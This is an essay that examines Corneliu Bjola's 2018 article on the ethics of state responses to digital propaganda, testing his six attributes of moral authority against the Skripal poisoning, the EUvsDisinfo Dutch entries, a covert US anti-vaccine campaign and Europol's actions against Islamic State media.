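# Corneliu Bjola on the ethics of countering digital propaganda

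## The 2018 article and its argument from moral authority

Corneliu Bjola is Professor of Digital Diplomacy at the University of Oxford. According to his university profile page, *Corneliu Bjola*, he heads the university's Digital Diplomacy Research Group and works on how digital technology changes diplomacy, including ways of countering propaganda and, more recently, the uses of artificial intelligence. In *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda* (2018), published in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Bjola asks how a state can answer another state's disinformation without losing the moral ground it is trying to protect. He argues that the state has to keep its moral authority, which requires six attributes: truthfulness, prudence, accountability, integrity, effectiveness and responsibility. The article does not mention AI.

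### The setting

The article belongs to a roundtable on alternatives to war, which the political theorist James Pattison edited. The other contributors, according to Carnegie Council's *Just Out* (2018), were Alex Bellamy, Cécile Fabre and Michael Gross. Philosophers have written a great deal about when a state may go to war and much less about what it may do instead. This is also a gap in the theory of war, because most just war theorists permit war only when it is preferable to the alternatives, and judging that requires knowing what is wrong with them.

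Russia's operation around the 2016 US presidential election made the subject urgent. As RealClearWorld's *The Return of Great-Power Subversion* (2021) recounts, paid trolls spread falsehoods about Hillary Clinton on social media, while state-sponsored hackers stole and leaked her aides' emails, targeted election systems in all 50 states and got into voter databases. Bjola's subject is the use of information for propaganda. He leaves the break-ins aside and assigns illicit ways of obtaining information to the separate field of hacking.

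Bjola opens by reporting that the Russian campaign reached more than 150 million Americans before the election, almost eight times the audience of the main evening news broadcasts on a given night. He adds that by January 2018 the European Commission had identified some 3,500 pro-Kremlin items that contradicted publicly available facts. These figures measure reach and volume, but not how many people changed a view or a vote. Comparing a whole campaign's exposure with one night of television also makes the campaign's reach look larger than it is.

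Democracies have traditionally put free expression ahead of fighting disinformation in peacetime, and Bjola thinks they had good reasons. In his account, the balance shifted with the idea of hybrid warfare, which holds that a state should use non-military means, prominently including disinformation, alongside its armed forces at every stage of a conflict. If an adversary fights like that, the lines between war and peace and between combatants and civilians blur. Bjola even suggests that the long-term effect of digital propaganda on how a state functions can "arguably" be as great as that of a conventional attack. He offers no estimate of the effect, and he soon concedes that people disagree about what counts as harm here and that the full impact sometimes shows only in hindsight. However, his argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because it requires only the weaker claim that disinformation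 does enough harm to warrant some response.

Bjola defines digital propaganda as the deliberate attempt to spread information on digital platforms to deceive and mislead, and he uses "disinformation" almost interchangeably with it. A counter-intervention is any action that exposes, contains, punishes or prevents disinformation. Whether something counts as digital propaganda depends on the purpose of the person spreading the information, whoever that person works for. So a government that sets up fake accounts to discredit foreign trolls is also spreading digital propaganda, even if its cause is better.

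This creates a dilemma. If the state does nothing, the operation against it continues, but if it fights back with similar methods, its opponent can reply that everybody does this, and the state's own complaint starts to look like more propaganda.

### Moral authority as a source of power

Moral authority is a standing that leads others to give an actor's arguments priority. Bjola treats it as a power resource, like money or troops, that an actor can use to win support for its aims and deflect challenges to them. Unlike those resources, it lasts only while the actor's behaviour meets certain moral expectations.

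He takes the idea from three bodies of work. In *Moral Authority as a Power Resource*, Hall (1997) studied the medieval papacy and compared moral authority with money. A coin has value in a market because people there accept it as payment. Similarly, moral authority influences people when the actors in a political system share a convention that it settles disputes, as they did in medieval Europe. When the emperor Otto IV seized papal lands, Pope Innocent III released Otto's subjects from their oaths and in 1211 excommunicated him. The German princes revolted, Otto could not find a priest to marry him to Mary of Brabant, and by 1214 he had lost the throne despite his superior military and economic means. Hall credits Otto's fall mainly to the pope's moral authority, though Innocent had also appealed for help to Otto's most dangerous enemy, the king of France.

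In *The UN Secretary-General and Moral Authority*, Kille (2007) applies a similar idea to a tightly constrained modern office, arguing that a Secretary-General's influence on world affairs often depends on how the international community regards his moral authority. Finally, Bjola takes from William Wohlforth and colleagues the observation that small and middle powers use moral authority to gain status as a "good power".

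In all three, the authority depends on other people's regard. One of Hall's main examples, the preaching of the crusades, also shows that this kind of authority can work whatever the merits of the cause. He finds it difficult to name any present-day transnational institution whose moral authority is as effective as that of the high medieval papacy. This is awkward for Bjola, because Russia and the states it targets recognise no common moral authority, and it isn't obvious what convention gives one government's moral claims more weight than another's. The best answer is probably that the audience is only the state's own public, its allies and whoever is still undecided, rather than the whole international system. Bjola's argument doesn't require anyone to persuade Moscow, and his main success story fits this reading, since he credits Britain with winning over public opinion and its allies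 after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal.

Bjola distinguishes two levels more sharply than his sources do. The normative level concerns how an actor earns standing, through the attributes it must have and the requirements it must meet before others have reason to listen to it first. The strategic level concerns what the actor can do with that standing, such as rallying allies behind sanctions or dismissing a denial. When using that standing, the actor should draw on its sources of moral authority without eroding them.

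The two levels are supposed to reinforce each other. When the gap between them becomes unsustainable, Bjola writes, the actor's moral standing collapses and its capacity to affect outcomes is likely to decline. He states the mechanism only briefly, but an example shows how it could work. If allies believe a government's accusations because they think it is careful with evidence, each new accusation relies on that reputation and also gives them fresh evidence about whether the government deserves it. If the government exaggerates and they notice, they lose their reason for believing it, and they will treat its next accusation, even an accurate one, as they would a claim from any interested party. The opponent also gains, because it can now say that the government amplifies disinformation instead of containing it.

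Bjola is less clear about how fast a government loses moral authority. In one place he describes standing as collapsing, but in his conclusion he writes that moral authority "slowly decays". The difference has some practical importance because a government that expects slow decay may think it can risk a few lapses. He does not work through a case of collapse that would help decide between the two descriptions.

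### Three questions and six attributes

Set out as premises (the numbering is not Bjola's), the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To counter disinformation successfully, a state needs others to give its arguments priority.
2. They will go on doing so only while it has moral authority.
3. To have moral authority, it must make the case that disinformation has harmed it, that it has standing to act, and that its reaction is appropriate.
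4. Making that case takes six attributes.
5. So a state that wants to counter disinformation must cultivate the six.

The three questions in the third premise parallel three principles of just war theory, the tradition of thought on when and how states may fight. Whether disinformation has harmed the actor corresponds to just cause, whether the actor has standing corresponds to legitimate authority, and whether the reaction is appropriate corresponds to proportionality. Bjola calls the comparison "rather limited", chiefly because a missile strike does its damage at once and in plain view, whereas the damage from a disinformation campaign may take years to show. Another difference, which he does not discuss, is that a war is wrong if it fails the test of just cause, whereas a counter-intervention that fails one of Bjola's tests loses the actor some authority, and a further argument is needed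 to show that it is wrong.

The harm done by digital propaganda is open to dispute, and the culprit can easily hide behind a false account. Bjola therefore asks for two attributes that concern evidence. **Truthfulness** means documenting the harm as accurately and compellingly as the available information allows, without deliberate omissions or overstatements. He recommends publishing the raw data of an operation, which he thinks is easier than with hacking because the platforms can collect and release the data without the government having to reveal its secret techniques. **Prudence** means taking attribution, or identifying who is behind an operation, extremely seriously. When direct proof is technically impossible to obtain, a government can use intelligence and open sources to show a pattern of earlier conduct, and it can invite the accused state to respond.

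Many organisations can counter disinformation, but that ability alone does not entitle them to do so. Bjola's examples include an EU task force, a US government centre, the Ukrainian non-governmental organisation StopFake, and the Lithuanian Elves, some five thousand volunteers who hunt for fake accounts. His version of legitimate authority is looser than the traditional one, which usually reserves the right to wage war to states. Governments have money and expertise, but audiences, especially foreign ones, distrust their communications. Independent groups are more credible but often short of funds.

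Three attributes are meant to show that an actor of either kind deserves its standing. **Accountability** means submitting to public scrutiny, because errors can have severe consequences and there are often no real checks on how such bodies decide what to act against. The EU's unit had already made one error by the time Bjola wrote. **Integrity** is consistency between an actor's stated aims and its actions, which leaves no basis for charges of hypocrisy, incompetence or malice. **Effectiveness** is the capacity to contain or eliminate disinformation.

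The last question, about the reaction itself, has one attribute, **responsibility**, which means responding in a measured way that considers the circumstances and the likely harm from the disinformation. Bjola turns this into a scale of permissible responses, which grow stronger as disinformation becomes more frequent and more harmful.

### A deception that nobody discovers

The second premise is open to an objection. Suppose a government secretly runs a network of fake local accounts to counter a hostile state's propaganda. The accounts work, nobody traces them, and the government keeps its reputation for honesty. If the six attributes are meant to preserve moral authority, and moral authority consists in how others treat an actor's arguments, then this government seems to have lost nothing.

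To state the worry more exactly, let *g* be what the deception gains, *L* the value of the authority the government would lose if discovered, and *p* the chance of discovery. Deception is then worthwhile whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. As *p* approaches zero, almost any gain is enough. A government that reads Bjola this way would conclude that it should deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught.

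Real authority sometimes rests on a secret. Kurt Waldheim served two terms as UN Secretary-General, an office whose influence, on Kille's account, depends heavily on moral regard. Washington Monthly describes him as "eventually disgraced because of his Nazi past", but that came after the two terms.

Bjola does not consider the objection, but his distinction between the strategic and normative levels offers a reply. The government with the fake accounts can still use its standing at the strategic level, but at the normative level it has lost what earns that standing. It is not truthful, and its actions do not match its stated aim of protecting honest debate. It also fails on accountability from the first day, because it hides the operation from scrutiny. The gap between the two levels therefore opens when the government deceives, even if others find out only later.

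This seems right as far as it goes. It shows that Bjola's criteria condemn the secret deception, and that a government cannot claim to satisfy them merely because it has not been caught. His wording also gives it some support. He writes that the three questions address key elements of moral reasoning and *hence* the answers count as sources of moral authority. On that reading, the authority follows from the moral considerations, so the attributes are not just whatever keeps an audience's support.

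But the reply depends on what "standing" means. If it means deserving to have one's arguments put first, the deceiver lacks it because deceiving people is wrong or because officials owe the public an account of what they do. Those reasons, rather than moral authority, then explain why the government should refrain. "Standing" could also mean actually having one's arguments put first, but the deceiver still has that, so the argument becomes only a warning about the odds of getting caught. Bjola needs the first sense for his ethics and the second for his claim about power, and he switches between them without saying so. A scrupulous government may also deserve a hearing and not get one, because its audience distrusts it for older reasons.

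The argument is probably easiest to defend if it treats the attributes as duties in their own right, and the loss of authority as a further, self-interested reason to observe them. A government that doubts the duties still has to consider *p* and *L*, and neither is likely to be small for a state that publicly accuses others of lying. This version lacks an independent defence of the duties. Bjola draws some of their plausibility from just war theory, but warns that the comparison has limits.

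### Whether effectiveness is a moral attribute

Effectiveness is the only one of the six attributes that is not recognisable as a virtue of a person or an institution, since a liar or a censor can be effective. Bjola includes it because he holds that the capacity to contain disinformation has "an intrinsic moral value as it helps protect and enhance" a "right to communicate" online. This reasoning is contradictory, because a capacity that is valuable for helping to protect something else has instrumental rather than intrinsic value, and its worth depends on whether it actually protects that thing.

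The right to communicate is also a less certain foundation than it sounds. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative notes that it is not an established right in international law, and traces the proposal to Jean d'Arcy, a French public servant, in 1969. For this right, Bjola cites the *Statement on the Right to Communicate* (2003) by ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression. The statement uses the right as an umbrella term for existing rights, and its main concerns are media that all sound alike, government control of the media, and poor communities that cannot make themselves heard.

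Several of the rights under the umbrella, including freedom from undue restrictions on content and the right to communicate anonymously, limit what a state may do about disinformation. ARTICLE 19 holds that a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve one of a short list of legitimate aims and be necessary to achieve it. A programme that unmasked every anonymous account and deleted every doubtful post might be very effective at containing disinformation, but it would violate the right that is supposed to give its effectiveness moral value.

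Effectiveness has a moral role, but a smaller one than Bjola gives it. Counter-interventions risk harming innocent people, such as a journalist wrongly included on an official list of propagandists. If the measure has no real prospect of reducing disinformation, nothing offsets that risk. Just war theory similarly requires that a war have a reasonable chance of success, but this requirement doesn't give the stronger army a better right to fight.

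On that reading, effectiveness is a threshold that a particular measure has to clear. Bjola instead counts it as evidence that an actor deserves standing. He says that scarce resources can make a non-governmental organisation less effective, so a careful fact-checking group with a handful of staff would, oddly, have a weaker claim to act than a well-funded ministry, only because it has less money. He does not say how to weigh the three attributes of standing against one another, so it is also unclear whether the ministry's results could make up for a lack of openness.

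## Evidence and standing: the Skripal poisoning, a mistaken EU list and a covert US campaign

Truthfulness and prudence govern how a state presents its evidence. Bjola accepts that "a certain degree of politicization might be inevitable", but thinks a truthful and prudent government gains a "moral shield" against the charge that its reaction has no merit. His model is Britain's handling of the Skripal poisoning.

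### Britain's case against Russia

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent left Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia critically ill in Salisbury, in southern England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. Scientists at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, had identified the substance as a Novichok nerve agent. May added that Russia had made such agents before and could still make them, had a record of state-sponsored killings, and regarded some defectors as legitimate targets.

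The laboratory only identified the nerve agent, and the rest of the case was the kind of pattern that Bjola recommends using where direct proof is missing. May also allowed for a second explanation, that Russia had lost control of its nerve agent, and gave Russia until the end of the next day to say which was true. Russia refused to answer without a sample. Britain then expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and by the end of March more than twenty other countries had expelled Russian officials too.

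This was fairly prudent, although little more than a day is a short time to account for a chemical weapon. The government's record on truthfulness is weaker. Later that month, an interviewer from Germany's Deutsche Welle asked the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, how Britain had established so quickly that the agent came from Russia. Johnson replied that the people at Porton Down had been "absolutely categorical". The Foreign Office also tweeted that the laboratory's analysis had made clear that the agent was produced in Russia. On 3 April the laboratory's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, told Sky News that his scientists had not verified the precise source, and that the government had also used other evidence to reach its conclusion. The Foreign Office deleted the tweet. Ministers said Johnson had meant only that the laboratory had identified the agent. His answer can be read that way,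 but the interviewer had asked how Britain knew the agent came from Russia.

Bjola mentions none of this. His only source for the case is a newspaper article of 16 March 2018, but another of his notes cites a story from 27 April, so the dispute was public while he was still writing. Britain kept its allies despite the dispute. On 4 April, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), Russia proposed a joint investigation and lost by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. The abstentions might suggest that undecided governments were harder to convince than friendly ones, though governments could have abstained for many other reasons.

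Later findings supported the accusation. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name its source. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two men whom May described as officers of Russian military intelligence. A public inquiry under Lord Hughes examined the death of Dawn Sturgess, who had come into contact with the same chemical in a discarded perfume bottle. It concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal. Russia denies any part in it. Ministers were right about who did it but careless about what the laboratory had proved. The standard of truthfulness applies to the account of the evidence as well as to the accusation, because people who cannot see the intelligence depend on the government to tell them how much each piece of evidence shows.

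The Skripal case is also an odd model for countering disinformation, because the main harm was a poisoning. Doctors could examine the victims, and an independent laboratory could test the chemical. A government complaining about false posts has no such physical evidence and often cites a large number instead.

### What the 150 million counted

Bjola's own article opens by saying that more than 150 million Americans were "exposed" to the Russian campaign before the 2016 election. The figure comes from Facebook. In *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), the company's general counsel told the Senate Intelligence Committee that about 126 million people "may have been served" content from pages linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran the trolls. Some 29 million received it directly, and the others may have seen it because people they knew shared, liked or followed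 it. Facebook added about 20 million people on Instagram, according to Fortune's *Here’s How Many People Saw Russian-Backed Election Posts on Instagram* (2017). Stretch put the total at "a little less than 150 million", according to *Facebook*, a report in the Washington Examiner.

The figure, slightly below 150 million, thus counts people whose feeds may have contained at least one item, whether or not they looked at it. Facebook's count ran from January 2015 to August 2017, and 56 per cent of the appearances of the agency's adverts came after the election. Stretch also estimated that the agency's material made up about one in 23,000 items in Americans' news feeds. Facebook had an interest in making the problem look small, but a careful account would include this estimate as well as the total. Fortune reports that at the same hearing the committee's Republican chairman, Richard Burr, said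 it was impossible to measure the operation's impact.

Bjola took the total from a newspaper, and the mistake matters little in an academic essay. A government that opened its case with the same mistake would fail his test of truthfulness and give the accused state an easy reply.

Twitter later released the posts of accounts it attributed to foreign campaigns. This is the sort of raw data Bjola asks for, and it let outsiders test for harm. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined it with a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users, whom the pollster YouGov questioned several times between April 2016 and the weeks after the election. The researchers also collected posts from the accounts these people followed. One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the potential exposures to Russian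 accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so most of the material went to people who probably favoured Donald Trump already.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers over time and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in policy views, perceived polarisation or voting. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the result does not quite exclude an effect that could matter in a very close state. However, only about a fifth of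 American adults used Twitter, and Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states too.

The study has other limits. The researchers knew what was in users' feeds but not what users read, and they could not assign exposure at random. They covered one platform and left out the hacked emails. They also had to trust Twitter's list of Russian accounts, because the company has not publicly explained how it compiled the list.

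More recent work suggests that studies like this may miss part of the effect. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, examined eleven false stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife had supposedly bought. The Russian-aligned operation Storm-1516 released them between July 2023 and December 2024, largely through paid influencers. In the week a story came out, posts with its keywords rose from almost none to about 7.5 per cent of all posts on X about the couple. The share of posts alleging corruption rose from about 10 to 17 per cent, and Google searches for the stories also rose. The rise in corruption claims lasted only a week each time, but the operation kept releasing new stories.

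A study of direct exposure would count someone who heard such a story secondhand as unexposed. Warren and colleagues argue that the earlier null results could therefore substantially understate the impact. Their own evidence concerns attention, though, and they did not test whether anyone came to believe the stories. They also assume that nothing else in those weeks made people talk about the same things. Still, a change in what people discuss is a harm that a government could document fairly well, and alleging it is a more modest claim than alleging a stolen election.

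### Whether the wrong depends on the harm

Bjola's first consideration is whether the actor has been harmed, which is open to question if a campaign may have changed hardly any votes. In *Influence, War, and Ethics*, Cibralic (2023) offers a basis for complaint that does not require evidence of changed votes. Cibralic rejects the main legal descriptions of foreign influence, as warfare or as a violation of sovereignty or self-determination, and looks instead at whether speakers lie about who they are and at the quality of the information. Listeners use a speaker's identity to judge how far to trust what they hear. A false identity gives them a worse basis for deciding how to vote, even if they would have voted the same way anyway.

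On this view, the deception is wrong whether or not the speaker is foreign, because an American who poses as a different kind of American can do the same thing to a listener. Cibralic also points out that a foreign campaign needs willing locals to pick up its material, which makes it hard to separate foreign influence from a country's own debate.

Measured effects still have some relevance. Cibralic builds on five factors that the legal scholar Duncan Hollis proposed for judging influence operations, including the actual effect on people's agency, but gives most weight to false identity and false content. Such deception seems enough to justify complaining about fake accounts and exposing them. It is less help in deciding on a stronger response, because Bjola's scale ties stronger responses to greater harm, and a government that cannot show much harm should stay near the bottom of it.

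Cibralic would also resist Bjola's comparison of propaganda to a military attack. Outside an armed conflict, the language of war risks escalation and can make scattered activities look like one coordinated threat.

Governments also have a practical reason not to exaggerate, apart from protecting their reputations. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. An essay from the Social Science Research Council similarly warns that stories about the campaign's direct effectiveness can worsen the threat to democratic norms. If so, a government that exaggerates such a campaign's effects helps its opponent, even if nobody discovers the exaggeration.

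### The Dutch entries

The EU set up its East StratCom Task Force in 2015 to expose Russian disinformation, and the task force publishes a database of examples on its website, EUvsDisinfo. In early 2018 three Dutch outlets, the regional newspaper *De Gelderlander* and the websites GeenStijl and The Post Online, sued the EU because the database included their articles. They dropped the case after the task force removed the entries. In March the Dutch parliament asked its government to press for the site's closure, but the site stayed open.

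Bjola mentions the episode only in an endnote to his remark that mistakes in this work "could have severe consequences". It deserves more attention because it shows what accountability requires in practice. The outlets got their correction by going to court, which a blogger or a small local paper might not be able to afford. Bjola asks governments to let an accused state answer, and a newspaper has at least as good a claim to be heard first when an official body plans to list its work beside Kremlin propaganda.

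The database now carries a notice that an entry does not necessarily mean that an outlet has links to the Kremlin or intended to mislead anyone. The notice is fairer to the outlets but fits poorly with the site's name, since disinformation normally implies intent. The task force is part of the EU's diplomatic service, so it is subject to general EU oversight. The European Parliament has a say over its budget, the European Ombudsman can take complaints about it, and the European Court of Auditors can examine its work. In 2021 the auditors said that the project's position inside the diplomatic service raised questions about its independence, because people could take its findings for the EU's official view. These bodies mostly act after entries are published, and none of them approves entries in advance.

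### Volunteers and the governments that pay them

An independent group avoids some of these problems. StopFake, founded in Ukraine in 2014, checks information and teaches people how to assess the media. It says it wants a clear line between journalism and propaganda. Bjola writes that such groups keep their greater credibility only "so long as their political independence is well established".

A government may be tempted to gain that credibility by paying an outside group to do the work. Bjola does not discuss this, but his condition about independence shows the difficulty. The group is useful because people don't regard it as the government's voice, and they may change their minds when they learn who pays it. StopFake has taken grants from the British and Czech governments. Moscow can cite those grants to discredit its fact-checks, even though the grants don't make them wrong. Outsourcing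 also weakens accountability, because a parliament can question a minister about a grant more easily than a private group about each of its judgements.

The US Global Engagement Center, which Bjola uses as his American example of a state body, faced this problem when conservatives attacked it for funding a British non-profit that also rated American news sites. Congress let the centre's authority lapse in December 2024, and the State Department closed its successor office in April 2025.

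Openness about funding and a published procedure for corrections would help, but neither would solve the problem of reach. News organisations and others checked nearly all of the eleven Zelensky stories, often quickly, but Warren and colleagues found that posts debunking the corruption claims made up less than 0.4 per cent of the discussion about him on X.

### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

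When a government copies its adversary, the attribute it most plainly loses is integrity. Bjola warns both states and independent groups against misleading people as their opponents do. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had misled people in this way during the pandemic.

The campaign began in spring 2020 and ran until mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, whose operators posed as Filipinos and which matched descriptions from former US military officials. The operators created most of the accounts in summer 2020 and used them to disparage Chinese masks, test kits and, later, the Sinovac vaccine, under a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military also aimed messages at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, claiming that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden.

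A senior defence official acknowledged the secret propaganda against China's vaccine. The Pentagon defended it by saying that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus. The case therefore closely fits Bjola's dilemma, since a state answered disinformation with more disinformation.

Sinovac's Covid vaccine was the first to become available in the Philippines, in March 2021. By June of that year, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated. Nobody has shown how much the campaign contributed to this low rate. Supplies were short, and an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public confidence.

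*The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* (Skerker, 2023) offers a more detailed test than Bjola's warning. Skerker teaches at the US Naval Academy and published the work before the campaign became public. The test has four questions: whether the content is deceptive or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred; whether the audience is morally liable to be deceived; whether the purpose is just; and whether the side effects are proportionate to that purpose. People become liable when they violate others' rights, plot to do so, or enter an activity such as espionage, where each side expects the other to lie. Enemy intelligence officers are therefore liable to be deceived, but ordinary members of the public are not.

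The vaccine campaign does badly on this test. The messages were deceptive, and the readers were civilians deciding how to protect themselves from a disease. Limiting China's influence might be a legitimate aim, since Skerker allows states a wide range of national security purposes. But he says states must not subvert another state's public health system, and he notes that lies about epidemics can lead people not to protect themselves. It is hard to see what gain against China could be proportionate to that risk.

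Skerker's reasons are also firmer than Bjola's. He holds that deception treats people as instruments of somebody else's plan. On that view, the wrong to the Filipino readers was complete before Reuters published anything. Bjola can argue that the United States had forfeited its entitlement to trust, but he says little about what it owed the people it deceived.

Bjola and Skerker differ over whether true information may be spread under a false name. In the 1960s the CIA distributed imitation East German magazines that included accurate reports the authorities would have suppressed. Skerker is inclined to think this was justified, because it served to undo an unjust deception, though he worries about reprisals against readers. Cibralic reaches a similar view about an imagined case in which US officials hide their identities while giving Latin American media accurate information about Chinese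 activities. Bjola's standard of integrity looks stricter, since a government that condemns fake identities abroad and then uses them is open to a charge of hypocrisy even if the information is true.

Bjola is probably right about a state that has built its case on honesty. Readers who discover the false name have little reason to believe the content was accurate, and discovery is a real possibility. According to Reuters, Facebook's staff had recognised military accounts by summer 2020 and warned the Pentagon about them. Skerker's exception is also narrow, because he allows deception of non-liable people only in rare cases where the reasons "can be justified to the target audience". An East German who wanted uncensored news might have accepted such reasons, but a Filipino who had put off a vaccination on the advice of an invented neighbour would not.

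## How strong a response may be: Islamic State media and Russian state broadcasters

The Filipino readers of the vaccine campaign had done nothing to justify deceiving them. Responsibility, the last of Bjola's attributes, concerns people like them as well as the propagandists, because it governs how strong a response may be and whom it may harm.

### Frequency as a guide to harm

Bjola takes the distinction between narrow and wide proportionality from just war theory. In his use, a narrow response affects only the direct perpetrators and is proportional to the harm they did. A wide response may also affect the decision-makers behind them. It may even affect people who are not liable to bear its burden, such as the general public, if that is the lesser evil because it prevents substantially more harm.

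Bjola cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan for the distinction between narrow and wide proportionality, but McMahan defines it differently. For McMahan, narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who are liable to be harmed, and wide proportionality concerns harm to everyone else. An official who orders a disinformation campaign is liable if anyone is, so McMahan would assess action against that official under narrow proportionality, while Bjola puts it under wide proportionality, along with harm to bystanders.

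It is difficult to match a response to a harm that takes time to appear. Bjola therefore adds the frequency of operations as a second guide, and offers three "rough prescriptions":

1. Defensive measures, when the incidence of disinformation is minimal and the harm is diffuse.
2. Narrow action against direct perpetrators, when the frequency is significant and the harm is plausibly serious.
3. Wide offensive action against perpetrators and decision-makers, even at the risk of affecting non-liable people, when the frequency is high and "the possibility of a great harm is reasonably certain".

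Read literally, the last condition requires only that a government be fairly sure great harm is possible, which is a weak standard for harming innocent people. Bjola probably means that the great harm itself must be reasonably certain.

Bjola explains responsibility through Peter Strawson, who argued in the lecture *Freedom and Resentment* that people hold one another responsible through attitudes such as resentment, which respond to the goodwill or ill will of others. If someone treads on a friend's hand, it may hurt as much from clumsiness as from contempt, but the friend has reason to resent only the contempt. On Bjola's account, a state that reacts to disinformation with measured anger communicates that it expects goodwill. Stronger reactions become justified if none comes, though the victim can suspend them if the accused state offers a plausible excuse. A state should give the benefit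 of the doubt before the harm appears, but not once the frequency of the operations is "all too visible".

Repetition is good evidence of ill will, but a weaker measure of harm. A careless editor might explain one false story on a state channel, but probably not fifty. However, a malicious campaign can still be inept. Total harm depends on the average harm of each operation as well as the number of operations, so a government that knows only the number knows little about the total. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful effect from the many Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, whereas the eleven stories that Warren and colleagues studied visibly shifted discussion on X. The two studies measured different outcomes, but they give little reason to expect harm to rise with the number of items.

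The count also depends on how a government monitors disinformation. A monitoring unit that doubles its staff will probably find more, even if the amount has not increased. The government must also choose whether to count posts, stories or whole campaigns, and automated production makes that choice even harder.

Bjola's prescriptions also cover only cases in which frequency and harm rise together. Suppose a hostile state acts once, circulating a forged official notice just before a close election that sends thousands of voters to the wrong polling stations. The low frequency points to defensive measures, but the serious harm points to a much stronger response. Or suppose the state publishes thousands of silly posts that hardly anyone reads. Bjola says that frequency determines what is permissible only "in part", alongside harm, but he doesn't say which should prevail when they conflict. Harm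 should prevail, so a government may act firmly against the forged notice even though it is the first, but should stay with defensive measures against the silly posts, however many there are.

### The operation against Islamic State media

Bjola's example of a stronger response is a set of joint operations by the EU, Canada and the United States against Islamic State media outlets. He calls them "an ethically plausible template" for action against state-sponsored networks too, when those networks try to undermine elections, referendums or foreign policy decisions. He classes the operations as pre-emptive because they inflict some pain on the opponent to make future operations harder to start. By 2018, though, Islamic State had been publishing for years, so the authorities were also interrupting propaganda already under way.

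The operation Bjola cites began on 25 April 2018. Belgium's federal prosecutors led it with support from Europol, the EU's police agency, and eight countries took part. The authorities seized servers in the Netherlands, the United States and Canada and acted against Islamic State's abuse of internet domain registration, according to *Assessing Europol's Operation Against ISIS' Propaganda* (2018), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. The targets included the Amaq news agency and al-Bayan radio. Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, said the authorities had "punched a big hole" in the group's ability to spread propaganda online, DW reported in *International police cripple IS media outlets* (2018).

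Al-Bayan returned on 29 April under a Russian domain, and Amaq on 1 May. ICCT found that the flow of propaganda on Telegram, the messaging app from which supporters copied material to the rest of the web, stayed quite steady. It judged the disruption minimal, but thought the seized servers might yield useful intelligence. The official assessment, from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, is more favourable. *EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019) credits the operation with finally taking down the group's web infrastructure and forcing it to rely on social media and messaging apps, where investigators could then concentrate. But the group had been moving to Telegram since 2015, so the operation can at most have hastened the shift.

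Better evidence exists for two later Europol actions on Telegram. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, published by the British security research centre CREST, analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. An action in October 2018 had a modest effect, while another in November 2019 produced a large and lasting fall in activity. Channels that jihadists created after the first action survived for an average of 302 days. Those created after the second survived for 14, because the authorities and the platform kept up the pressure. Police also worked offline alongside the 2019 action. Even so, Islamic State had a web presence in June 2024, when authorities took down servers in four countries that supported its media, according to Eurojust's *Major takedown of critical online infrastructure to disrupt terrorist communications and propaganda* (2024).

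Bjola's source for the April operation is a news story from the day Europol announced it, and the headline reported success only as Europol's claim. By his own standard of effectiveness, the operation is a weak model to follow. Later evidence suggests that persistence matters more than one dramatic strike, but persistence also prolongs the harm to bystanders.

Bjola warns that offensive action may lead to online profiling of certain communities and may amplify the message. Profiling is more than a theoretical risk. In 2017, Spanish police seized servers that let investigators identify what Eurojust calls 52,000 "possible consumers" of the group's propaganda. Some of them may have been dangerous, but researchers, journalists and curious teenagers also visit such sites.

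### Whether the template fits a state

In *Toward an Ethical Framework for Countering Extremist Propaganda Online*, Henschke and Reed (2021) set out three grounds on which a liberal democracy may disrupt extremist material: significant offence, a high chance of significant harm, and a persistent pattern of extremist communication. They admit that much depends on the word "significant" and that they leave it undefined. Islamic State media qualify on any plausible definition, since they showed beheadings and incited murder. A persistent pattern can also justify removing a whole site instead of single items. Henschke and Reed, like Bjola, therefore give repetition moral weight, but they treat it as evidence of character and do not let it replace evidence of harm.

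State disinformation fits these grounds less well. Henschke and Reed have mainly violent harms in mind, so a false story about a politician's villa would not obviously count. A state broadcaster also mixes propaganda with ordinary news and opinion, and closing it removes both. When the authorities took down Amaq, they destroyed very little that anyone had a legitimate interest in reading. Russia can also retaliate in ways that a terrorist group cannot. After the EU banned its channels, the Kremlin promised similar measures against Western media.

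Henschke and Reed derive a government's right to take down material from a social contract, in which citizens give up certain rights in return for security. This kind of moral authority is a right to decide, whereas Bjola's is a claim to be heard first. The contract also implies that a government that blocks a foreign channel must justify the block mainly to its own citizens, who lose access to the channel, and should give them some way to scrutinize and appeal the decision.

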